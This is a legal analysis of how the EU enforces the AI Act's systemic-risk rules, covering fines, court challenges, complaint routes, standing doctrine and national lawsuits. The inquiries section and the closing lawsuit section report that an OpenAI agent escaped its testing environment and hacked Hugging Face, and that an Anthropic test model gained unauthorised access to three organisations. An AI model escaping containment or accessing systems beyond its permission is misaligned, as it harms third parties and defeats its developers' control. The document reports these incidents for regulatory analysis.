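Suppose the Commission fines a company €200 million for two breaches, and the General Court finds that it proved only one. The judges could reduce the fine to €120 million and end the case there. In theory, they could also decide that the Commission had underestimated the remaining breach and raise the fine to €220 million. The courts have long had the same power in competition cases and rarely increase fines, but the possibility gives a company some reason to hesitate before bringing a weak appeal.

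This power covers only fines. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw a model, the court can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one, such as an order to remove a single dangerous feature.

Going to court does not automatically postpone payment or suspend an order. The provider has to ask a judge for a suspension and show, among other things, that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. This is difficult to show for a fine because the Commission can repay the money. It may be easier for a withdrawal order because customers who move to a competitor's model may never return. In competition cases, the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of immediate payment, and an AI company would probably ask for the same.

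### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, a model that Anthropic was testing gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told EU officials about the incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

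The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

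In August the Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. It left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

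OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the Commission's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

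The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The experts told Virkkunen that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices. They also worried that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A formal alert from the panel could give the AI Office grounds to evaluate a model, but none of the reports about the meeting mentions an alert.

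In November the news service Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

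The Commission seems to have sent at least two rounds of requests. It wrote to more than 30 companies in August, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking to October. The "additional information" reported in November could refer to a third round or equally to the October requests, which also asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests in August, so they may have had one round, two or three.

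By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission would then have to set out preliminary findings and consider each company's reply before it could impose a fine.

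Fining a provider could take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social media company X in December 2023 and did not fine it until December 2025. That fine, of €120 million, covered only part of the case. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long, a decision would come around the end of 2028, by which time the models involved would probably be obsolete.

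### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The companies' best defence may be that the tests fell under Article 2(8), the AI Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape from a testing environment.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an escaped agent into service.

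A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

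The comparison is a good argument for a law that covers such escapes, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the Act. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company had placed the model on the market or put it into service, and a company does neither when its model escapes against its wishes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so an unreleased model might not be subject to the systemic-risk rules at all.

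Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), does make an exception for "testing in real world conditions", to which the Act can apply. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data about how an AI system performs. That definition fits a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients much better than a test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment but in which the model reached the internet and hacked a real company.

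A narrower case would avoid some of these difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market, and they must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models, including risks that stem from development. An escape might be evidence that a company had underestimated what its models could do, or that it used the same weak security for its released models. The Commission could then fine the company for poorly assessing a product on the market, without having to show that the Act applied to the test itself. If the company later released the model that escaped, the Commission could also examine whether the company took the incident seriously in its risk assessment for that release.

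The questions reported in November would suit a case of this kind, since they were about how the companies had changed their practices after the incidents. Stanciuc reported that Bloomberg's sources argued more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The more the Commission relies on what happened during research, the more likely the companies are to invoke Article 2(8).

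The exemption does not let either company ignore the requests for information. Both provide models on the EU market, so the AI Office may ask how they meet their duties for those models. They could dispute a question solely about an unreleased model, but a false answer would be hard to defend.

The dates may also be a problem, because both companies disclosed these breaches in July 2026, before the Commission's power to fine AI providers began on 2 August. The systemic-risk duties had applied since August 2025, so a company could have broken them in July, but it would object to a fine under a power that did not yet apply. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate after 2 August.

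## Complaints to the AI Office and challenges in the EU Courts

The Commission alone decides whether to turn its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic into formal proceedings. Outsiders can try to influence such decisions by reporting a suspected breach to the AI Office, or by suing the Commission if it does nothing. But few of them have a formal right to complain about breaches of the systemic-risk rules, and the EU's courts would probably dismiss most lawsuits from those who don't.

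Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties in Articles 53 to 55, which include those on systemic risk. Downstream providers, the scientific panel and insiders each have a formal way to report problems to it.

### Downstream providers

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model provider has broken the Act. They email a signed form to the AI Office, explaining why they qualify as downstream providers, what happened and which rules they think the company broke. The European Commission promises a reference number, confidential treatment and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit. It sets no deadline for dealing with a valid complaint.

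A complaint under Article 89(2) can concern the systemic-risk duties as well as the documents that model providers owe their customers. The maker of a legal research assistant could report that the model it runs on has poor cybersecurity, even if the assistant works perfectly. The complainant need not have suffered a loss.

Some NGOs might be able to complain as downstream providers. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* covers anyone who provides an AI system that integrates an AI model, even for free. An environmental group that offers the public a free chatbot for searching planning documents could qualify, and could then complain about the risk assessment of the model its chatbot uses. The AI Office might object if the group had built the chatbot only to gain the right to complain, although the definition doesn't exclude such groups.

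Read literally, the definition does not require the complainant to use the accused company's model. This could matter to a company like Hugging Face, which an OpenAI agent hacked during a test. To complain, Hugging Face would have to show that it provides an AI system built on a model, because being hacked does not give it that right. The AI Office might also insist that the model be OpenAI's.

Complainants must give their names. The accused company can see the complaint file when it exercises its rights of defence, and the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing the file, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing. A start-up whose only product runs on one company's model may not want to accuse that company of breaking the law.

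### Residents and NGOs

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the relevant "market surveillance authority", which is usually a national regulator. For some AI systems the authority is the AI Office, which has an online complaint form. But the instructions in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* exclude breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so residents and NGOs have no formal right to complain about systemic risk.

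AI systems and models are easy to confuse because one company often makes both. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Under amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A resident can use the form to complain that such a company's chatbot fails to tell people they are talking to a machine, but not that the company never checked whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

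An NGO could try going through a national authority instead. Article 88(2), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets these authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their work requires it. For example, the NGO might complain about a tutoring app and persuade the authority that the fault lies in the model behind it. Article 88(2) sets no deadline for the Commission's reply, but if the authority asked about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, the Office would have to say within four months whether it would act and explain any refusal.

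Anyone can still write to the Commission, which can investigate on the basis of an ordinary letter. EU citizens are entitled to a reply in their own language, but not to an investigation.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The second ground would be useful if a company had failed to notify the Commission.

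The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 experts on the panel and requires a majority of them to approve an alert, which would be 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can close the alert without acting, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons for doing so, although it must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a provider.

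Ignoring an alert would still be awkward for the Commission, which appointed the experts. Outsiders can try to persuade the panel to issue one, since its members may prepare an alert on their own initiative. If at least three members want a hearing with outside groups, the chair can ask for one, and the hearing's conclusions must be public. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

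### Insiders

People with a professional connection to a model provider, such as employees, contractors and suppliers, can report the provider anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool has a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test may be more useful to the AI Office than any customer, because much of the evidence is inside the company.

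The AI Office also makes more definite promises to insiders than to downstream providers. It has committed to confirming receipt of a report within seven days and reporting back on its investigation within three months, or six at most, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies and advised on the channel's policies, said it could not verify how well the protections worked in practice.

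Since 2 August 2026, EU law has explicitly protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to Koivula and Koch. But AIWI explains that some people who can use the reporting channel, such as an engineer in California, have no EU protection against being fired for it.

### Whether a complaint can force the Commission to act

Under Article 6 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission must also hear a downstream provider before closing proceedings that the provider's complaint started. The provider cannot see the Commission's file, because only the accused company has a right of access.

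The complainant probably cannot force the Commission to open proceedings. Under Article 5 of the same regulation, the Commission "may" open them, and the regulation has no procedure for rejecting a complaint. If the AI Office takes no action on a complaint, the right to a hearing never arises.

A complainant could argue that a right to complain would be worthless if the Commission could ignore every complaint. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also entitles people to have the EU's institutions handle their affairs fairly and within a reasonable time. These are good arguments for requiring the Commission to read a complaint properly and answer it, but weaker ones for requiring it to open a case, because a regulator can study a complaint carefully and still decide that other cases matter more.

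The Court of Justice rejected a comparable argument in 2005 (C-141/02 P). The mobile phone company max.mobil had complained about the licence fees that Austria charged, and the Commission wrote that it would not pursue part of the complaint. The Court held that the letter had no binding legal effects, so the company could not challenge it. A downstream provider could reply that max.mobil wanted action against a state and relied on a treaty article that gave it no right to complain, whereas Article 89(2) expressly gives downstream providers that right.

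### Direct and individual concern

Article 263 TFEU allows people and companies to ask the General Court to annul a binding act of the Commission. They can always challenge a decision addressed to them, but they normally have to show that a decision addressed to someone else is of "direct and individual concern" to them. An easier test applies to some acts that lay down general rules, but not to a decision about one company's model.

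The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann* (25/62) in 1963. The Commission had refused Germany permission to lower the customs duty on clementines from outside the Community, and Plaumann, an importer in Hamburg, challenged the refusal. The Court held that a decision addressed to someone else concerns a person individually only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann failed this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

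The test makes it very hard for residents and NGOs to challenge the Commission. In *Greenpeace* (C-321/95 P, 1998), the Commission had provided EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. Greenpeace and local residents objected that Spain had not carried out the environmental impact assessments. The Court held that the funding did not affect the residents any differently from other people in the area, and that Greenpeace had no better claim than they did. It added that the Spanish courts, where Greenpeace had already challenged the permits, could protect their rights. This argument is less convincing for an AI model, which needs no national permit.

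In 2021 the Court applied the same test to families who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak (C-565/19 P). They pointed out that climate change harms each person differently, for example a farmer through drought and a hotel owner through flooding. The Court said this was not enough to distinguish them individually. This is perverse for systemic risks, because the more people a dangerous model could harm, the harder it is for any of them to show individual concern.

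Downstream providers that complain have a better chance of bringing a challenge. In *Metro* (26/76, 1977), a German wholesaler had complained to the Commission about an electronics manufacturer's distribution system. The Court allowed the wholesaler to challenge the Commission's decision approving the system, because the law gave people with a legitimate interest a right to complain. A downstream provider could use this precedent to challenge a decision to close proceedings that began with its complaint. Its case would be especially strong if the Commission had closed them without hearing it.

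### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

Article 265 TFEU allows a lawsuit when an EU institution unlawfully fails to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act, and the institution then has two months to define its position. If it does not, the claimant has another two months to sue. A refusal counts as a position, so the Commission can usually end such a case by replying to the claimant's request.

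The claimant must also show that the Commission had a duty to act and that the missing act would have been addressed to them or concerned them directly and individually. The banana importer Star Fruit lost partly because the Commission has discretion over whether to sue a state.

A case about air fares is even closer to the position of an AI safety group. Lord Bethell, a British politician who led a campaign for cheaper flights, wanted the Commission to investigate price-fixing by airlines. The Court dismissed his case in 1982 (246/81) because he had asked the Commission to open an inquiry into other parties and take decisions about them, rather than a decision about him. Being a regular customer of the airlines gave him no right to demand an investigation.

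### An NGO with evidence about a model

Suppose an NGO pays researchers to test an AI model on sale in the EU. They find that the model gives far more help with attacks on water systems than its provider has disclosed. The NGO has no AI product of its own, so it cannot complain as a downstream provider. On 1 March 2027 it sends the Commission the results and formally calls on it to open proceedings.

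If the Commission has not answered by 1 May, the NGO has until 1 July, plus the ten extra days the court allows for distance, to sue the Commission for failing to act. The General Court would very likely dismiss the case, because the NGO wants the Commission to open proceedings against a company and the Commission has no clear duty to do so.

If the Commission replies in April that it has other priorities, it has defined its position, so a lawsuit for failure to act would fail. The NGO could ask the court to annul the letter instead. But the letter does not change the NGO's legal position, and the courts generally do not let people challenge a refusal to adopt an act unless they could have challenged the act itself.

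The Commission might instead open proceedings and close them a year later. The closing decision would have legal effects for the provider but not for the NGO, which would still have to pass the *Plaumann* test. The money the NGO spent on research probably would not help, since any other group could have commissioned the same tests. It would have the same problem if the Commission accepted weak commitments from the provider. The court would not decide in any of these cases whether the provider had assessed the risk properly.

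The NGO might have a better chance of being heard if the provider challenged a fine in court. Anyone with an interest in the result can apply to intervene in support of one side. The General Court allowed BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, to support the Commission against Google in the *Google Shopping* case. An intervener can offer arguments and evidence, but it cannot ask for a higher fine if the Commission does not seek one.

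### How competition and data protection law treat complainants

Competition law and the GDPR both give complainants stronger rights than Article 89(2) does. The Commission enforces competition law against companies much as it enforces the AI rules, while national authorities enforce most of the GDPR.

| | AI model rules | Competition law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Downstream providers | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Anyone who believes the unlawful use of data concerns them |
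| Time for a first substantive response | No deadline | Four months, as a target | Three months |
| Formal decision if the regulator rejects the complaint | No provision | Yes, if the complainant maintains it | Yes |
| Court that reviews the rejection | Unclear | General Court | National court |

Regulation 1/2003 gives people with a legitimate interest the right to complain about a breach of competition law. If the Commission intends to reject a complaint, a companion regulation requires it to explain why and give the complainant at least four weeks to respond. The complainant can ask for the documents behind the Commission's provisional view, except for business secrets. If the response does not change the Commission's mind, the Commission must reject the complaint by formal decision. That decision is addressed to the complainant, who can therefore challenge it without passing the *Plaumann*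 test.

A challenge may still not lead to an investigation. In *Automec II* (T-24/90, 1992), the car dealer Automec asked the Commission to make BMW supply it again after BMW's Italian subsidiary ended its contract. The Commission refused because an Italian court was already dealing with the dispute and there was too little at stake for the Community as a whole. The General Court accepted this, holding that the Commission can set priorities and need not investigate every complaint. But the Commission must examine a complaint carefully and give reasons, which the court can check for errors of fact and law. A procedure like this would make enforcement of the rules for AI models more accountable, and the Commission would still control its own workload.

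Part of the reasoning in *Automec II* might even help a downstream provider. The court said that complainants cannot demand a ruling on whether a breach occurred, except in matters within the Commission's exclusive power. In competition law, national courts and authorities can usually deal with the breach instead. Since the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI model rules, a downstream provider could argue that it is entitled to a ruling. A court might disagree, because the law in *Automec II* gave complainants much more detailed rights.

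Copying competition law's rule on who may complain would not help every NGO. In its notice on complaints, the Commission accepts that a consumer association can have a legitimate interest if the breach affects its members as buyers, but it excludes organisations that act only in the general interest. Under such a rule, a consumer group whose members pay for chatbots might qualify, but a group worried about engineered pandemics probably would not.

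Data protection complainants have the strongest position. Under the GDPR, a complainant can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not report on its progress or outcome within three months. Complainants can also ask certain non-profit organisations to represent them. In the *SCHUFA* cases (C-26/22 and C-64/22, 2023), two people wanted a German credit agency to delete records of their past insolvency, and the data protection authority rejected their complaints. The authority compared a complaint to a petition and argued that courts should check only whether it had handled the complaint. The Court of Justice held instead that national courts must fully review the substance of decisions on complaints.

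Even the GDPR does not entitle a complainant to have a company punished. In C-768/21, an employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, but the customer wanted the data protection authority to act against the bank and fine it. The Court held in September 2024 that the authority did not have to do so if the bank had already taken the measures needed to end the breach and prevent another.

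The GDPR's rules would be difficult to apply to systemic risk without changes. A data protection complaint concerns information about a particular person. If a model could help terrorists make a weapon, millions of people would have roughly the same complaint, and an AI Office with 140 staff could not investigate it separately for each one. Lawmakers could instead give the right to recognised organisations, as the EIA Directive does with environmental NGOs.

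### The Ombudsman, documents and environmental review

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, such as unreasonable delay or a failure to answer letters. EU citizens, EU residents and organisations based in the EU can complain without showing individual concern, if they have contacted the institution first. The NGO with evidence about the water systems could therefore ask the Ombudsman to investigate a year without a reply. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's file and recommend that the Commission give a proper answer, but cannot order it to open proceedings. The Commission can reject the recommendation, though doing so may embarrass it.

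The same people and organisations can request documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply and another 15 to reconsider a refusal. If it still refuses, the applicant can challenge the refusal in the General Court because it is addressed to them. Even an NGO that cannot sue over the lack of an investigation can therefore challenge a refusal to release documents about it.

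Someone who requests documents from the Commission might not get the most useful ones, because it can refuse to release them if this would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Portuguese environmental group LPN complained to the Commission about a planned dam on the river Sabor, then asked to see its file on possible infringement proceedings against Portugal. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume that releasing such a file would harm its investigation, without examining each document (C-514/11 P). The Commission would probably ask for a similar presumption for files on AI companies. A request for general statistics, such as how many downstream complaints the AI Office has received, would be more likely to succeed.

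Environmental NGOs can also reach the EU courts without meeting the *Plaumann* test. In 2017 the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that the EU gave the public too little access to its courts, partly because of that test. The EU left the test in place but widened the Aarhus Regulation, which lets environmental NGOs ask an EU institution to review its own decision or failure to act. Since 2023, members of the public can also make such a request through an NGO or a lawyer if there are at least 4,000 of them, including at least 250 from each of five member states. The institution normally has 16 weeks to reply, and the applicants can challenge the reply in the General Court.

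This procedure covers only acts and omissions that may contravene environmental law. An NGO might argue that the AI Act counts as environmental law, because Article 1 lists environmental protection among its aims and the EU courts interpret the term broadly. But the Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention the environment. The argument might be worth trying if a company had ignored evidence that its model could help someone poison a river. It would be very weak in a case about election interference or an AI agent that hacked another company.

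## Suing a model provider in national courts

An outsider who cannot make the Commission act could try to sue the AI company in a national court. According to *Recital 170* in the AI Act's preamble, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights and freedoms are harmed by AI systems. But a recital does not create a right to sue, and this one concerns people already affected by an AI system. It is little help to someone who wants a company to redo a poor risk assessment before its model harms anyone.

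An outsider could bring four main kinds of case. Some could lead to an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Tort law, in the last row, covers compensation for wrongful harm.

| Type of case | Who can sue | What they must show | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim based on Article 55 | Unclear | Breach of a duty that protects the claimant | Compensation or an injunction, depending on national law |
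| Representative action | An organisation designated to protect consumers | A breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests | An injunction, or redress for consumers |
| Product liability | A person who has suffered injury, damage to property or loss of data | A defect that caused the damage | Compensation |
| National tort law | Usually the person harmed or threatened | Usually fault, damage and a causal link | Compensation, sometimes an injunction |

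### Whether Article 55 protects individuals

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act expressly entitle people to claim compensation from a company that breaks them. The AI Act has no such provision, so a claimant would have to argue that the duties in Article 55 protect individuals even though the text does not say so. The Court of Justice has dealt with similar arguments in cases concerning grapes, bank deposits and diesel cars.

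Muñoz, a Spanish company, grew a grape variety called Superior Seedless. A competitor broke an EU regulation by selling the same variety in the UK under other names. Muñoz complained several times to the British inspectorate, which did nothing, so Muñoz sued the competitor. The High Court agreed that the competitor had broken the regulation but held that a grower had no right to sue over it.

The Court of Justice disagreed in *Muñoz* (Case C-253/00, 2002). It held that regulations by their nature give individuals rights that national courts must protect, and that these rules could be fully effective only if traders could enforce them against competitors. Private lawsuits would supplement official checks and discourage practices that are often hard to detect.

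An AI company could use the same argument against a rival. The AI Act is also a regulation, and skipped evaluations are harder to detect than mislabelled grapes. A company that spends months testing a model has good reason to object if a competitor saves time and money by skipping the tests, although it may worry about being sued in return. *Muñoz* is less useful to a resident or an NGO, because the Court relied on the aim of the regulation in that case, which was fair competition between traders.

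The depositors in the European Court of Justice's *Paul and Others* (2004), usually called *Peter Paul*, were less successful. They lost their savings when a German bank outside any deposit-guarantee scheme went bankrupt in 1997. A German court awarded each of them about €20,000, the minimum that EU law guaranteed, because Germany had implemented the directive on these schemes late. They sued the state for the rest, arguing that the regulator had supervised the bank badly. The Court of Justice held that EU banking directives could aim to protect depositors without giving them a right to compensation for bad supervision. It noted that supervision is complex and must protect several interests, including the stability of the financial system.

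*Peter Paul* is a stronger precedent against suing a regulator than against suing an AI company, since the depositors were not suing the bank. But its main point is that a law can aim to protect people without giving them rights, and a court could easily apply that to Article 55. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to air pollution in 2022 (C-61/21), when it held that a resident of the Paris area could not claim compensation from France under EU air-quality rules, even though those rules exist partly to protect health. People in his position can still ask a court to make the authorities adopt a plan to clean the air.

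The diesel case is more helpful to claimants. A buyer sought compensation from the manufacturer of a Mercedes whose software reduced the recirculation of exhaust gas in cold weather, which increases nitrogen oxide emissions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had interpreted the rules on car approvals and emissions as protecting the public but not a buyer's financial interests. The European Court of Justice held in C-100/21 that the rules protected both, according to its *Press Release No 51/23* (2023).

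The emissions regulation had a general environmental aim. But manufacturers also had to give each buyer a certificate that the car complied with EU law, and the Court found that this created a direct link between manufacturer and buyer. States must therefore let buyers claim compensation if an unlawful device has caused them damage. The German court responded in June 2023 by allowing buyers damages of between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

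In a later case, the Court added that a manufacturer does not escape liability just because an authority approved the vehicle, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation*. By the same reasoning, an AI company could hardly defend itself by arguing that the AI Office received its Model Report without objecting.

AI companies don't give their users a certificate like the one that came with the Mercedes. The nearest equivalent is the information that Article 53 requires them to give downstream providers. Those providers could argue that this information creates a similar direct link, but the argument would help them enforce Article 53 rather than the systemic-risk duties.

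German law also allows claims for damages when someone breaks a law intended to protect the claimant. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* (2025) examines whether German private law can enforce the copyright duties in Article 53, and classifies the whole AI Act as public law. That classification does not rule out private claims, because emission limits for cars are also public law and can still support them.

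The best argument that Article 55 protects individuals is that systemic risk includes harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which individuals suffer. But the definition concerns large-scale harm, and the Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising how companies reduce it. The duties are also vague, so a judge would find it harder to decide whether an evaluation was "state of the art" than whether a grape has the right name.

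A member of the public would therefore probably lose a case that relied on Article 55 alone. A competitor would have a better chance, particularly against a company that had skipped an evaluation altogether.

### Actions on behalf of consumers

Directive 2020/1828 lets designated organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers for breaking any EU law on its list. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to that list. An organisation can seek an injunction to end or prevent an unlawful practice without proving that anyone suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. It can also seek redress for consumers, such as compensation or a refund.

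To bring a case in another member state, an organisation must be non-profit, have consumer protection as part of its purpose and have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months. A group that exists to prevent AI disasters might not qualify. If it didn't, it would have to persuade a consumer organisation to sue, much as Sweden once expected small environmental associations to rely on large ones.

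The breach must also harm, or be capable of harming, the "collective interests of consumers". The AI code of practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Manipulation fits the directive best. If a company never tested whether the model behind its chatbot manipulates users into harmful decisions, the people at risk are its own customers. The other three are harder to fit. An attack on the electricity grid would harm everyone in a city, including people who have never used the model, and the company would argue that they were at risk as residents rather than as consumers.

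A consumer organisation could reply that the directive covers possible harm and that its list of laws includes product safety rules, so physical danger can be a consumer matter. This argument is persuasive when a dangerous product is in the consumer's own home. A court might not extend it to terrorists misusing a model, because almost any threat to the public would then become a consumer matter.

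The company could also argue that Article 110 does not apply to the systemic-risk duties, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. The organisation would answer that Article 88 determines which public authority is in charge and does not prevent lawsuits. It could point to a German case about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest online platforms, which the Commission also enforces. In 2025 a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from using Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. Meta objected that the consumer organisation had no right to sue under that act. The court held that it had this right in principle, but refused the injunction on the merits.

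National courts also apply the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces against the largest platforms. A German court ordered TikTok to redesign its website so that users can easily stop it from using their personal data to choose videos, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*. An injunction can therefore make a large technology company change its product without a Commission decision.

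A few organisations have already tried to use the AI Act in this way. MediaLaws' *TikTok and X faces class action suit* describes four actions in Germany by SOMI, a Dutch non-profit authorised to bring cross-border cases for consumers. The actions seek injunctions and damages under several laws, including the AI Act, according to *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025), a press release from SOMI's lawyers, Spirit Legal. SOMI announced them in February 2025, six months before the systemic-risk duties began to apply, so they were not originally about those duties. No reported case appears to rely on Article 55.

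Collective claims for money are also difficult in Germany because the consumers' claims must be sufficiently similar. A Dutch consumer organisation sought at least €750 for each German user of X over alleged breaches of the GDPR, according to Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR*. MTR Legal's *Class action against “X” for data protection violations not admissible* reports that Berlin's highest civil court dismissed the case as inadmissible on 4 May 2026. People harmed by an AI model might have even less in common. One might lose savings to a scam, while another might miss an operation because of a cyberattack on a hospital.

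### Product liability and tort law

Someone who has suffered harm may be able to sue without relying on the AI Act. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the provider of a model inside another company's chatbot.

Claimants must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. The directive would not cover a risk such as mass unemployment, one of the concerns behind an American product liability claim described in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator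 of ChatGPT*.

The new rules make evidence easier to obtain by letting the court order the company to disclose relevant documents if a claim is plausible. These might include its systemic-risk assessment. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements that aim to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A claimant might find it easier to show that Article 55 is such a requirement than that it gives individuals rights, because the test depends on the harm the article aims to prevent.

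Claims for negligence depend on national tort law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Rules on evidence therefore still differ between member states.

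National tort law can sometimes prevent harm as well as compensate for it, and Dutch law is particularly useful because it lets organisations sue in the public interest. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell over its contribution to climate change, and in 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned that target in November 2024 but accepted that Shell had a duty of care to limit its emissions. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

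A Dutch foundation could argue that releasing a powerful model without adequate testing breaches the provider's duty of care. It would not have to show that Article 55 gives it any rights, but it could cite the article and the code of practice as evidence of what a careful company does. It would still have to show that a Dutch court could hear a case against a company based in California.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack

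Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an AI safety group, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but in California and under California law. It filed the case in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, alleging that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the hack, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law. A California law in force since January prevents companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

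LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the hack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. California's standard is much easier to meet than the *Plaumann* test in the EU courts.

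LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents. OpenAI says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". Even if LASST wins, the injunction would prohibit a particular kind of harm but would not require a new risk assessment.

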